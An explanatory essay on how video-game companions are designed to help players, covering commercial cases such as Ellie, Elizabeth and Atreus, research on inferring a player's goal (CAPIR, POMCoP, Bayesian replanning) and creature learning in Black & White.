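Letting guards ignore Ellie makes the game less realistic. Players who see her run right past a guard learn that he isn't really looking, and a game about hiding depends on the feeling that he is. Kill Screen describes the decision as a difficult compromise. By 2019 the studio wanted to undo some of it, and *The Last Of Us 2 Wants To Solve The Problem Of Companions* (2019) treats enemies ignoring their allies as a fault for the sequel to fix. Newman said the problem had improved dramatically, but he still described a tricky balance between an ally who gets spotted and one who is never around. The compromise seems right for the first game, since players can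 forgive a guard who behaves oddly more easily than a companion who keeps getting Joel killed.

*Wildlands* uses the same trick with one exception. As long as nobody has spotted the player, enemies can't see the squad, unless the player orders the soldiers to move somewhere while a guard is looking. Players are therefore penalized for their own bad orders but not for the squad's bad decisions.

The game goes further when the squad shoots on command. The player can mark up to three enemies, and each soldier appears to fire at one, but the program kills the targets directly, so the soldiers can't miss. A shot can even bend round a corner, though if the target is inside a bunker with no possible line of sight, a soldier reports that he can't take it. Rolland's team called this the "Magic Shot". A miss would alert the whole camp even though the player had done everything right.

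### Ashley has to stay in danger

Capcom couldn't have enemies ignore Ashley, because protecting her is the point of much of the game. In the original *Resident Evil 4*, Leon constantly told her to wait or follow, and a stray bullet could end the game, according to PCGamesN's *Resident Evil 4 Remake makes Ashley's character a lot better*. Players could also hide her somewhere safe, clear out the enemies ahead and come back for her.

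The remake removes that option. Players can tell Ashley to stay close or keep some distance, but she always follows. Ampo admitted that hiding her had been fun in some ways, but said it made her disappear for long stretches, which felt like a waste of the character. Stewart reports another reason, that nobody in her position would want to be left alone.

With Ashley always in the fight, Capcom made her injuries less likely to end the game. She no longer has a health bar, but she collapses if she takes too many hits, and Leon has to revive her. Another hit while she is down ends the game. Enemies can also carry her off, and the player loses if they take her too far away, but Leon can shoot the kidnapper or stab him at close range. A Capcom representative quoted by Kotaku said the change should make her feel less like "a second health bar to babysit".

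The player therefore has a few seconds to help Ashley, whether she ran into the enemy or Leon left her exposed. The game treats both cases the same way, so it doesn't need to determine which one happened. Stewart thought players would have to watch her more constantly, so the remake may have changed the babysitting more than it reduced it. But Ashley is more useful between fights. She crawls through narrow spaces to unlock doors from the inside, which lets her help without taking kills from the player.

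### Elizabeth leaves the screen

Irrational Games worked hard to keep Elizabeth in front of the player in *BioShock Infinite*, and at first it tried to do this in combat too. According to The Escapist, she became the centre of attention, which is infuriating in a gunfight. She was also bad at avoiding the line of fire. John Abercrombie called the problem "extremely frustrating" in *BioShock Infinite's AI lead on Elizabeth's difficult and frustrating birth*.

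The team then realised that players in a firefight didn't notice whether she was on screen, so the programmers moved her out of the way, had her find cover, and gave her the job of throwing supplies to the hero. KQED's *Three Highlights from the 2014 Game Developers Conference* (2014) says this job kept her connected to the action in the player's mind without making her someone to look after.

Walls and furniture blocked Elizabeth's throws. If the player could see her, she would have to run to a better position, through the fight and perhaps across the player's aim. When she is out of view, the player doesn't know where she is, so the program teleports her to a convenient place to throw from. To the player, she seems to have happened to be standing in the right spot.

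This works with information the game already has: whether Elizabeth is on screen, whether anything lies between her and the player, and exactly how much ammunition the player has. Almost everyone who is short of ammunition in a gunfight wants more, whether they plan to charge, retreat or hide, so Elizabeth can be useful without the game having to guess the player's tactics.

The trick fails if the player is looking at Elizabeth, so the team also made her throw up her arms and cover her head when she has to run through gunfire. She still takes a bad route, but she looks frightened rather than badly programmed.

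Irrational worried, much as Naughty Dog had with Ellie, that a character who only supplied things would seem like a machine. Naughty Dog made Ellie's gifts rare, while Irrational had Elizabeth also call out certain enemies, leaving the shooting to the player. Spoken directions are hard to follow during a fight, so the game also highlights the enemy with an effect like a theatre spotlight.

### Letting the player pick the moment

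The story of *God of War* is about Kratos and his son, Atreus, and Santa Monica Studio wanted their relationship to show in the fighting. This was difficult because Kratos is a god who, as the developer Shroff said in Game Informer's *Three Reasons Kratos' Son Won't Be Annoying In God Of War* (2018), clearly doesn't need help from a child.

The team arrived at this approach by trial and error. The official summary of Yoshidome's 2019 conference talk, *Raising Atreus for Battle in 'God of War'*, describes several archetypes for the boy, each with its own pitfalls. The team wanted to keep Kratos's way of fighting while making Atreus feel vital. PlayStation Blog's *Worlds Collide Episode 3* introduces Yoshidome's subject, the core combat system, as perhaps an even greater challenge than the boy's positioning. It says Atreus's combat went from "mediocre" to "empowering and eventful". This is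 the company's own promotion, so "empowering and eventful" deserves some caution, but "mediocre" seems more credible because studios rarely advertise that their early work was weak.

In the finished game, Atreus does some things unprompted, such as keeping a combo (an unbroken chain of blows) going. Shroff thought this made sense because it only enhances what the player is already doing. Atreus gives his most meaningful help when the player presses what the developers called the "son button". In Gamereactor's *Here is how the son button works*, Shroff explains that the button has Atreus fire arrows at targets that Kratos has engaged with.

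The division is sensible because the two kinds of help carry different risks. When Atreus extends a combo, the player is already attacking that enemy, but an arrow at the wrong moment could spoil a plan, for instance by provoking an enemy the player meant to leave until later. The button lets the player choose the moment, so the game only has to choose the target. The enemy Kratos is fighting is a good guess, though a player might sometimes prefer Atreus to hold off a different one.

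The button also lets the player time Atreus's arrows, so the player gets the credit when one lands at the right moment, even if Atreus is a strong companion. But it gives the player another thing to remember in a busy fight. Atreus also risks becoming the piece of equipment that Dyckhoff warned about if he does little that matters until the player presses the button, which may be why the studio left him some automatic moves.

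Valve gave the player control over Alyx without adding a button. In a nearly dark part of *Episode One*, the player originally had no weapon and used a flashlight to show her what to shoot. Steve Bond liked that this used something already in the interface. Playtesters disliked being unarmed, so Valve gave them weapons again, but players tended to keep using the light and enjoying it. The player needs the beam to see anyway, and nearly always wants Alyx to shoot an enemy standing in it.

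Elsewhere in the game, players lost control of the timing. Only Alyx could operate certain power boxes, and the player had to protect her while she worked. Jake Nicholson reports that this annoyed playtesters more than it entertained them. Alyx would either ignore the fight around her or stop working, and the player had to wait for her to finish. Valve let players operate the boxes themselves and concluded that when Alyx commits to a task in a changing situation, she has to finish it quickly.

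Control over timing may also reconcile two comments from Valve that seem to conflict. David Speyrer told GamesRadar that it isn't much fun to watch an NPC play the game for you, and that the player should solve most of the problems. But Walker says players often liked to sit back and watch Alyx shoot zombies with a shotgun. They could join in whenever they wanted, as he notes, so watching was their choice.

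### Helping without being told

A companion that always waits for a signal can't help with a danger the player hasn't seen. The bottle Ellie throws is useful because it arrives while the enemy is lunging, when the player may have no time to press anything. She acts without a signal, but her guess about what the player wants is very safe, because hardly anyone wants an infected enemy to reach them.

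*Wildlands* treats a fallen player the same way. A system called the Revive Manager picks a soldier to help. If enemies surround the player, the soldier clears the nearest ones with Magic Shots, and if the player fell somewhere awkward, such as a rooftop, the game teleports the soldier there. The developers could put so much effort into making the rescue succeed because they had little doubt the player wanted it.

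Companions have fewer safe guesses during stealth. The *Wildlands* squad avoids guessing by holding its fire until the player gives an order or attacks. Newman's allies in *The Last of Us Part II* can kill enemies quietly on their own. Suppose the player is crouching behind a wall, with one guard between them and the exit and a second guard watching the first. The player may be about to attack, or may be waiting for the first guard to wander off. If Dina stabs the first guard now, she helps if the player was about to attack but ruins the plan if they were waiting. Reducing her damage or making her invisible wouldn't help, because the second guard would still see his colleague fall. To act first and get it right, she would need some idea of what the player was planning.

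## Inferring a goal from the player's moves, and when to wait or ask

Researchers call Dina's problem with the two guards goal recognition, which means working out a person's goal from their actions. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) gives the usual definition. The recogniser starts with a description of the world and the possible actions, a list of goals the person might have, and a sequence of observations. It has to find the one correct goal on the list.

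While a companion is still unsure of the player's goal, it can act on its best guess, do something that would help with several goals, wait for the player to reveal more, or ask.

### Fern's model of assistance

Several research companions build on a general model of helping. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe an assistant that can observe everything except the user's goal. The user has one goal from a known list, and the two take turns to act. The assistant keeps a belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each goal, and updates it after every action by the user:

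new belief in a goal ∝ old belief in that goal × probability that a user with that goal would take this action

The assistant then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. The last term is the difficult part because it requires a model of how people behave. At first the assistant has no information about this user, so it assumes that people are close to rational and choose good actions more often than bad ones. It adjusts the model as it observes the user's actions.

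The assistant chooses an action by estimating how much each option would help with each goal and weighting each estimate by that goal's estimated probability. Doing nothing is one of the options, and it often scores best when many goals are still plausible.

Fern's team tested this on 12 graduate students. In one game, users fetched wood, food or gold on a grid of 49 squares, with a door on each side of every square. The assistant could open one door per turn. With its help, users needed 51 to 55 per cent fewer actions than the minimum possible alone. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

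Opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant had no reason to wait. Mistakes mattered more in the second game, where users cooked one of eight recipes and couldn't simply ignore an ingredient the assistant had fetched. The researchers didn't let the assistant pour anything into the bowl, because nobody could undo that. A cautious version of the assistant, which waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others, saved 54 per cent of the user's actions, while a bolder version saved 64 per cent. Acting early seems to have worked better here partly because the assistant couldn't take the one irreversible action.

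In a third test, the assistant suggested folders to a simulated computer user, based on 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. The user needed an average of 1.37 clicks to reach the right folder with an existing program and 1.23 with Fern's assistant. Part of the improvement came from making new suggestions whenever the user passed over the old ones. A game companion could do the same. If it holds a door open and the player walks past, the player has probably ruled out one goal.

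### CAPIR: which ghost is the player chasing?

*CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) adapted this model for games. In its test game, the player is a shepherd who hunts ghosts in a maze with a computer-controlled dog. The ghosts usually run away when the shepherd or the dog comes close. Only the shepherd can shoot, so the dog's job is to cut off the escape routes, and it doesn't help if it herds the wrong ghost.

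Fern's assistant assumes that the user keeps the same goal throughout. A player with three ghosts to catch changes goals several times, so CAPIR treats each ghost as a separate task and tracks which one the player is currently pursuing. Separating the tasks also makes the calculations manageable. In a maze with 100 free squares, a shepherd, a dog and three ghosts can be arranged in 100⁵ ways, or ten billion. With only one ghost there are 100³ arrangements, or one million, so the three separate tasks have three million in total.

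Before play begins, the program calculates the value of every pair of moves by the shepherd and the dog in each arrangement, which is the long-term reward they could expect if they played perfectly from then on. During play, it repeats four steps.

1. **Predict the player.** For each ghost, the program estimates how likely a player chasing it would be to make each move. The probability is proportional to e raised to the value of the move, assuming that the dog makes the best reply. Better moves are therefore exponentially likelier. A move worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, but the player can still make mistakes.
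2. **Allow for a change of goal.** In the paper's example, the player keeps the same target 80 per cent of the time and switches 20 per cent of the time.
3. **Update the belief.** The program multiplies the probability of each ghost by the probability of the move it has just observed, then rescales.
4. **Choose the dog's move.** It adds up the value of each possible move for each ghost, weighted by the belief, and picks the move with the highest total.

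Suppose there are two ghosts, A and B, and the dog starts by assuming the player is equally likely to be chasing either one. A step towards a ghost has a probability of 0.6 if the player is chasing that ghost and 0.2 if the player is chasing the other one.

| Player's move | Belief in A, with goal switching | Belief in A, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Towards A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
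| Towards A | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Towards B | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The first step gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B, so the belief in A becomes 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Before the second step, the program allows for a switch, which lowers the belief in A to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The second step then raises it to 0.39 ÷ (0.39 + 0.07), or about 0.85. Before the third step, the same allowance lowers it to 0.71, and the step towards B then lowers it to 0.45.

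Without goal switching, old evidence never loses weight, so after ten steps towards A, the player would have to take ten steps towards B to bring the belief back to even. With the 80 per cent rule, the belief in A never rises above about 0.89, and a single step towards B always takes it below a half. The dog therefore notices a change of mind quickly, but it may also react to a player who is only stepping round a pillar.

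The fourth step can soften that reaction. Suppose cutting off the right ghost is worth 10 points, cutting off the wrong one is worth nothing, and waiting at a junction between them is worth 7 either way. With a belief of 0.75 in A, going after A is worth 7.5 on average, so the dog does that. When the belief drops to 0.45, going after B is worth only 5.5, so the dog waits at the junction. With these values, it goes after a ghost only when it is more than 70 per cent sure.

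To test CAPIR, Nguyen's team asked 20 graduate students to play each of five levels twice, once with the program controlling the dog and once with an expert from the team controlling it. The order was random, and players weren't told which was which. After each level, they compared how useful the two dogs had been.

On the first three levels, players rated the program's dog as good as the expert's or better more than half the time. This is fairly weak evidence that the dogs were equally good, because two equal dogs would get as many "better" as "worse" ratings, and any ties would push the figure above half. The completion times are stronger evidence, and on those levels they were close for the two dogs. On the fifth level, which was larger and gave the ghosts more ways to escape, pairs with the program's dog took only 4.3 per cent longer on average than pairs with the expert's.

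The program's dog did badly on the fourth level, taking several turns to find the right target, while the expert was quicker. The player could take a path that seemed to lead towards any of the three ghosts. If each move is equally likely under all three goals, the update leaves the probability of each goal at one third, however many such moves the player makes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the confusion to the dog's starting belief, which always gave every ghost the same probability. The expert may have had some idea of which ghost people usually go for first. If so, knowing players' habits would help here more than a better way of interpreting their moves.

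### The value of a question

CAPIR's dog would never ask which ghost the player wanted, even if it could. The program scores each move as though the player's goal will be obvious from the next turn onwards, so finding out the goal adds nothing to a move's score. Macindoe illustrates the problem with a simple game. A contestant chooses between two closed boxes, one of which contains a pot of gold, and can pay a penny to learn which. Any sensible person would pay, but a program that plans as though it could see everything would not, because its plan assumes it can already see the gold.

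Now suppose the player is equally likely to be after any of three targets. Helping with the right one earns 10 points, helping with a wrong one loses 5, and asking loses 1.

- Guessing is worth ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 5 = 0 points.
- Asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, if the player gives a clear answer.

As the companion becomes surer, asking becomes less useful. A guess with probability *p* of being right is worth 15*p* − 5 points on average, so asking is better until *p* reaches about 0.93. The companion would therefore ask very often, but only because asking loses so few points. If a question in the middle of a fight loses 6 points, the companion should ask only when it is less than 60 per cent sure.

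Waiting can provide the same information. If each turn of waiting loses half a point and the player's next two moves reveal the target, waiting is also worth 9 points, and it doesn't interrupt the player. Waiting would have been less useful on CAPIR's fourth level because the player's path could stay ambiguous for several turns. Asking would have identified the target immediately.

In 2012, Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *POMCoP*, presented a sidekick that takes this kind of value into account. It plans actions that reveal the player's intentions or hedge against its own uncertainty. The underlying method works by simulation:

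1. The program picks a possible goal for the player at random, with likelier goals coming up more often.
2. It simulates a player with that goal and a sidekick playing on together. The simulated sidekick isn't told the goal and can respond only to what it would observe.
3. It does this thousands of times and chooses the first action that led to the best average result.

An early action that reveals the goal gets a higher score because the simulated sidekick makes better moves afterwards. The program can therefore calculate that a question is worth asking, without a special rule for questions.

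In his thesis, Macindoe tested this method on Cops and Robbers. The human has a particular robber in mind, and the sidekick has to help catch him in a maze with one-way doors. If the sidekick goes through the wrong door, it may not be able to get back. Macindoe ran each version 100 times on each of five maps, always with simulated humans.

| Version | Could it ask? | Its model of the human | Result |
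|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | Yes | Close to how the simulated human behaved | Best overall |
| Planner without questions | No | The same | Only slightly worse on most maps |
| Planner with a poorer human model | No | Assumed a human who coordinates perfectly | Similar to CAPIR's rule on most maps, and much worse on one |

On four of the five maps, the full planner asked its question within its first four actions. The version that couldn't ask had to wait for the human's moves to reveal the target, which usually hurt its performance only slightly. It did worse on a map where waiting would have let the human walk a long way in the wrong direction, so it often guessed at a door early.

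The poorer model used more sophisticated planning than CAPIR, but it failed because it assumed the human would follow the best joint plan. On one map, the best plan for catching certain robbers was for the human to stand still while the sidekick drove the robber closer. The simulated human instead took the shortest path to its target. The sidekick inferred from this movement that the human was after the blue robber, went through a one-way door and got stuck.

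These results probably overstate how well the full planner works, since its model closely matched the simulated humans. Real players would be harder to predict. The simulated humans also couldn't get annoyed by questions, so the tests don't show how much asking would bother real people.

The advantage also depended on how much harm a mistake could do. In the ghost game, Macindoe's planner did about as well as the simpler rule, because a dog that sets off after the wrong ghost can turn back. Planning to gain information helped most where the one-way doors made mistakes hard to undo.

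A companion can also learn more by choosing where to look. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one sensor to find out which of two destinations a person is heading for. A square on the way to only one destination is a much better place for it than a square on the way to both, even though the person will almost certainly cross the shared square. If the sensor on the unshared square goes off, the person is probably heading for that destination, and if it doesn't, they are probably heading for the other.

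In tests on a grid, Zhang and colleagues' observer tracked both where the person might be and where they might be going, and did significantly better than one that only watched passively. The method would suit a companion that can see only what its character would see. But the researchers assume that the person doesn't know about the observer and isn't affected by it. That may not hold in a game, where a player can see a companion hurry ahead to the fork in the corridor and may well follow it.

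### Helping before the goal is clear

A companion can sometimes help without knowing the player's exact goal, because the likely goals may share steps. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated a helper that looks for those steps. People stacked lettered blocks to spell one of several words, and the helper took turns with them. If the likeliest words were "mother" and "father", it could start on "ther" and leave the first two letters until later.

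The program judged how likely each word was by comparing plans for spelling it. If leaving out the user's moves would make a plan much less efficient, those moves were evidence for that word. The helper then worked on any feature shared by enough of the likely words. The threshold for "enough" was hard to set. Suppose "mother" and "father" each have a probability of 0.4.

- With a threshold of 0.7, the helper builds "ther", because the two words that need it have a combined probability of 0.8.
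- With a threshold of 0.9, no feature qualifies, so the helper does nothing.
- With a threshold of 0.3, the helper tries to put both the "o" and the "a" directly on top of the "t". That is impossible, so it finds no plan and again does nothing.

The team also had to choose how many turns to give the user before the helper joined in. If it joined too early, it sometimes made moves that didn't make sense to the user, but if it waited too long, the user had already done much of the work.

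About fifteen people watched or tried the demonstration at a conference. It wasn't an experiment, but it showed that doing nothing isn't always safe. In a few games, the helper picked up a block the user needed, failed to find a plan and then did nothing while still holding it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should at least have put the block down. A companion that stops in a doorway while it waits for more evidence would cause the same trouble.

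Some people also treated the demonstration as a puzzle and changed how they played so that the program could understand them. Freedman and colleagues wondered whether this defeats the purpose of a helper that adapts to people. Other research includes this behaviour in its theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, in which a robot helps a human achieve a goal that only the human knows. The robot updates its belief about the goal after each of the human's moves, and the human's best strategy depends partly on that belief. For instance, a person building one of two shapes might start with a block that only the intended shape needs. This seems reasonable between people working together, but players may resent having to make their moves clear to a companion that was supposed to save them effort.

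Guckelsberger and colleagues built a companion that keeps the player's options open instead of inferring a goal, and they had to correct two odd results. In one, the companion ignored an attacker if the player had enough health to survive the next two moves, because it looked no further ahead. They fixed this by having the companion's predictions treat wounded characters as more likely to fail at whatever they try, so that injuries reduce the player's options well before death.

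The other problem was that the companion considered every move the player might make equally feasible, including shooting the companion, so it sometimes fled from the player's line of fire. The researchers had it disregard moves by the player that would probably kill it, which amounts to assuming that players don't usually intend to shoot their own companion. They also suggest that learning how players behave would improve coordination considerably. Even a method designed to avoid modelling goals therefore seems to benefit from some knowledge of the player.

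Keeping the player's options open also gives the companion little help in choosing between them. In CAPIR's maze, the dog has to cut off one ghost and let the others go for now. If it tries to keep all the player's options open, it has no obvious way to tell which ghost the player is after.

### When a new belief should change the plan

A companion can recognise the player's goal correctly and still do the wrong thing because it is still carrying out a plan based on an earlier guess. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in games based on *Overcooked*, in which players share a kitchen and prepare dishes together. The agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose its next job. A separate Bayesian program estimates what the agent's partner is doing, such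 as chopping or washing up.

The agent abandons its current job only when the partner's recent actions would be unlikely under its existing estimate. That estimate must also have been stable for a while and be probable enough, and some time must have passed since the last change of plan. This again is hysteresis, applied to a belief instead of a distance, and it addresses the weakness in the ghost example, where a single stray step could overturn the dog's belief.

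In the most open of the three kitchens, Goel's agent recognised its partner's task 79 per cent of the time, and an older agent called ProAgent did so 78 per cent of the time. But in 41 per cent of the cases where ProAgent's estimate was right, it still did a job that didn't fit with its partner's, compared with 20 per cent for Goel's agent. Since their estimates were almost equally accurate, the improvement came from acting on them at the right time.

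Being selective also greatly reduced replanning. With one group of partners in that kitchen, the agent interrupted itself to replan about twice per game. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times, and one that replanned whenever its partner finished a task or held a relevant item did so 169 times. All three earned similar scores. With another group of partners, however, replanning every ten steps scored 515 points on average, compared with 337 for the selective agent. Systems trained specifically on the game also did better than Goel's agent in most settings.

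All the partners were computer programs, and the researchers wrote the list of possible tasks by hand. Human partners might pause, experiment or do two things at once, which would make it harder to tell when they had changed their minds.

### Why shipped games seem to do so little of this

Studios often keep their technology secret, so it is hard to know how much goal recognition commercial games use. Macindoe reported in 2013 that interviews suggested *BioShock Infinite* and *The Last of Us* used a mixture of behaviour trees and scoring systems, but neither studio had officially confirmed this. Since then, developers have mostly described their companions' positions, animations and combat rules, and have said little about assigning probabilities to what the player wants.

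Speed is one likely reason. According to Macindoe, a character in a modern game has at most a few milliseconds to make a decision. His planner took between 1.4 and 13 seconds on average in his small test games, running on a four-core computer. It could decide faster by simulating fewer possible futures, but then it usually took longer to catch the robber. Faster computers help, but speed is still a concern for newer kinds of companion. Computer Weekly reports that Ubisoft had to rethink how it ran its AI models to reduce delays in team-mates that respond to spoken orders.

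CAPIR is fast enough for games, so speed doesn't explain why they rarely use something like it. It does its heavy calculations before play begins. Updating a belief over ten goals then takes roughly a hundred multiplications, which is trivial for a computer that is also drawing a detailed 3D world.

The preparation is a bigger obstacle. The Singapore-MIT GAMBIT Game Lab made *Dearth*, a puzzle game about two shamans, as a research tool. The lab hoped to generate a sidekick's behaviour from a description of the game's rules instead of programming it by hand, and it used a variant of CAPIR for the computer-controlled partner. In the lab's *Introducing* (2009), the developers write that their greatest hurdle was getting an AI designed for turn-based play to work in real time. At first the partner ran into walls or didn't move at all. The AI files also took up many megabytes until the team shrank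 them to less than one megabyte each. By the end, the partner survived some levels even when the developers tried to get it killed.

*Dearth* shows that the approach can work in a small game with clear rules. Macindoe points out that big commercial games often have complicated physics, which programmers can simulate but can't easily write down as a list of what each action does. Someone has to create a simplified version for the planner. Studios have done this for some characters, such as those in the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, who plan sequences of actions to achieve their own goals. But Macindoe notes that this kind of planning doesn't account for the human's intentions.

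Goal recognition would also require someone to list the player's possible goals and describe how a player would pursue each one. Fern and colleagues think a designer can often write a useful list, even if it's incomplete, but they didn't know how an assistant could learn the list by watching. If the player's real goal is missing from the list, the companion may become confident about a wrong one, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. For example, a player who is just looking around the ghost maze will still seem to be chasing whichever ghost is in the direction they're walking.

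*IntentVLM* (2026) uses AI models trained on video and text to try to recognise people's intentions without a fixed list of goals, on the grounds that the possible goals in everyday settings are practically endless. This approach could eventually suit games in which players invent their own projects. However, it is a general system for interpreting human behaviour, and a companion would still need to work out how to help with the goal it recognised.

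Studios also need to know what their characters will do. Guckelsberger and colleagues name predictability and performance as the two industry requirements that might limit their method, and suggest that developers could lock the companion's behaviour before release or forbid certain actions. Goal recognition has a similar drawback. If a companion's behaviour depends on the player's last fifty moves, it may act differently each time it reaches the same doorway, and a tester who sees it make a mistake may struggle to reproduce it.

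The most convincing explanation may be that better guesses often wouldn't improve the game much. Macindoe's planner had no clear advantage when mistakes were easy to undo, and studios already work hard to make companions' mistakes harmless. Guards ignore Ellie when she runs past them, and designers place the destinations that Elizabeth moves towards. When a wrong guess would still do damage, a game can let the player decide, as *God of War* does with Atreus's arrows.

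Newer companions also take orders in ordinary language, which gives them much better evidence of a player's goal than movements do, but they still have to infer some things. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025), a research system for companions that follow players' instructions, tries to detect what players mean by vague orders and uses the distance and direction of nearby objects to work out which one they are talking about. The paper criticises the companions in the commercial game *Naraka* for concentrating on conversation and behaviour while neglecting what is currently happening in the game.

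## Learning from the player's example, praise and punishment

CAPIR's dog was slow to pick the right ghost on the fourth level partly because it knew nothing about the player's habits. A companion that remembers what it learned from earlier play can learn the player's habits. The best-known attempt in a commercial game is *Black & White* (2001), by the British studio Lionhead. The player is a god who rules villagers and raises an animal, such as an ape or a cow, that grows gigantic. The creature is supposed to learn what its god likes and do it without waiting for orders.

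*Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002), a student paper, explains how this worked, drawing on notes by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer. The player could teach the creature by doing something while it watched, by giving it commands, or by stroking or slapping it after it had acted. For example, if the player kept ordering the creature to attack one type of villager, it might start doing so on its own.

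The creature learned from its own experience too. It knew from birth that eating satisfies hunger, but not what to eat. If it bit a fence, the fence tasted horrible and left it hungry, so it became less likely to eat fences.

### Desires, beliefs and decision trees

Evans represented the creature's knowledge in three ways. For beliefs about individual objects, he used lists of values. For instance, a fence scored 1.0 as an obstacle to walking, a shallow river 0.5 and a rock 0.1. For desires, he used perceptrons, simple neural networks that multiply each input by a learned weight and add up the results. For beliefs about general types of object, he used decision trees, which are series of questions that end in a yes or a no.

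The program built these trees from the player's reactions. In Evans's example, the creature has attacked nine towns, and the player's response to each attack is scored from −1 (a severe beating) to +1 (a lot of stroking).

| Towns attacked | Player's feedback |
|---|---|
| Four friendly towns | −1.0 each time |
| Enemy, weak defences | +0.4 |
| Enemy, medium defences, Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy, medium defences, Aztec | 0.0 |
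| Two enemy towns, strong defences | −0.2 and −0.4 |

The program first splits these cases by the attribute that best groups similar feedback together, which here is whether the town is friendly. The creature learns never to attack friendly towns. The program then splits enemy towns by their defences, and the creature learns to attack weakly defended towns and leave strongly defended ones alone. For enemy towns with medium defences, the program splits the cases again by tribe.

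The main attraction of learned preferences is that nobody at Lionhead had to write a rule about attacking weakly defended enemy towns, and the player never had to put it into words. But the tree's question about tribes is based on one Greek town and one Aztec town. The player may have no opinion about Greeks and may just have stroked the creature a little longer that time. A programmer discussing the game in Slashdot's *Talking 'Bout Game AIs* warned that a tree with very many branches has probably learned a lot of noise.

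### A slap for eating a villager

Suppose the creature eats a villager when it isn't hungry, and the player slaps it. The player might mean that villagers aren't food, that eating is wrong, or that the creature shouldn't eat unless it's hungry. Suppose the creature then eats three more meals.

| Meal | Was the creature hungry? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | No | Slap |
| Pig | Yes | Stroke |
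| Grain | Yes | Stroke |
| Villager | Yes | Slap |

The pig and the grain show that eating isn't always wrong. But after three meals, "Is it a villager?" and "Am I hungry?" both separate the slap from the strokes perfectly, so the program has no good basis for choosing between them. If it chooses the hunger question, the creature will eat the next villager it meets when it's hungry, as in the fourth row.

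The second slap settles the matter. Evans's method, based on Ross Quinlan's ID3 algorithm, measures how mixed the feedback is with a quantity called entropy. If *p* is the share of slaps in a group and *q* is the share of strokes:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

Entropy is 0 if all the feedback in a group is the same and 1 if it is half slaps and half strokes. The four meals together have an entropy of 1. Splitting them by whether the food was a villager puts both slaps in one group and both strokes in the other, which lowers the entropy to 0. Splitting them by hunger puts one slap in one group, and one slap and two strokes in the other. The mixed group has an entropy of 0.92 and contains three of the four meals, so the average entropy is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69. The program therefore uses the villager split, and the creature stops eating villagers.

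The player could have stroked the creature for eating grain when it wasn't hungry, which would have taught the same lesson without losing a second villager. But the player would have had to know that the creature was confusing the two explanations. PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods in a world* describes similar training, in which the player slaps the creature for eating a person, pats it for eating a pig and slaps it again for eating a villager.

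The program can also use only the features its programmers have given it. If the player is angry that the creature ate the village's last farmer, but the program doesn't record how many farmers are left, it can't learn the right rule however often the player slaps the creature.

The player can also mislead the creature by not reacting to what it does. According to the training guide *Black&White creature training*, if the player ignores the creature when it eats a farmer and then rewards it for eating grain, the creature learns to be greedy and eats both.

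*Creatures*, an earlier game about raising small animals called norns, handled slaps more simply. According to Creatures Wiki, a slapped norn learns that the last thing it did to an object was bad, and it will probably avoid doing that to the same type of object again. Under this rule, one slap for eating a villager would mean "don't eat villagers". The rule couldn't teach a norn to attack enemy towns only when they are weak, but players can learn it quickly and predict what a slap will do.

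### Guessing why the player did something

Learning by watching is harder in one way, because the player gives no feedback and the creature has to work out what each action was for.

The villagers in *Black & White* do a very simple version of this. If the player puts a villager next to a tree, the game uses a lookup table to infer that the player wants wood, and the villager chops and delivers it until he dies or somebody interrupts him. The guess is usually right because players have few other reasons to put a villager next to a tree.

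Many of the player's other actions are more ambiguous. If the creature watches the player throw a tree into the village store, the player may want to help a village that is short of wood, clear the ground or just throw something. The creature acts on desires, so it has to connect the throw with the right desire to copy it usefully. If it connects the throw with helping, it will bring wood when the village needs it. If it connects the throw with playing, it may throw trees around whenever it's bored. The same ambiguity arises in goal recognition, but the creature can also form a habit from a wrong guess.

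Wexler writes that the creature kept a model of its god's personality and used it to decide what would please the player most. That model could help the creature work out why the player threw the tree. A player who has spent hours feeding villagers is probably trying to help them again, although generous players also throw things for fun.

Players could reduce the ambiguity by choosing what the creature paid attention to. A "leash of learning" strengthened whatever the creature learned by watching, so a player could tie it to a fisherman to teach it to fish. *Black&White creature training* recommends training a creature to water forests by first teaching it the water spell, with a big reward the first time it succeeds, and only then teaching it where to cast the spell. Some players gave a 90 per cent reward the first time, then 80 per cent, and so on down to 10. Teaching one thing at a time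 left the creature with fewer possible explanations for each reward, but the player had to do much of the disambiguation.

### "Eat more when it's tired"

One player complained on Slashdot that they had fed their creature because it was getting very hungry, and then rewarded it, but the game displayed a message that the creature would now eat more when it was tired.

A perceptron could produce this mistake if two of its inputs were high at the same time. Suppose, in an invented example, that the desire to eat is 0.6 times the creature's hunger plus 0.2 times its tiredness. When the player feeds it, its hunger is 0.9 and its tiredness is 0.8, so the desire is 0.70. The program credits the reward to tiredness and raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.5. Later, the creature is tired (0.9) but nearly full (0.1). Its desire to eat is now 0.51, compared with 0.24 under the old weights. If its desire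 to play is 0.4, it will now eat when it would previously have played.

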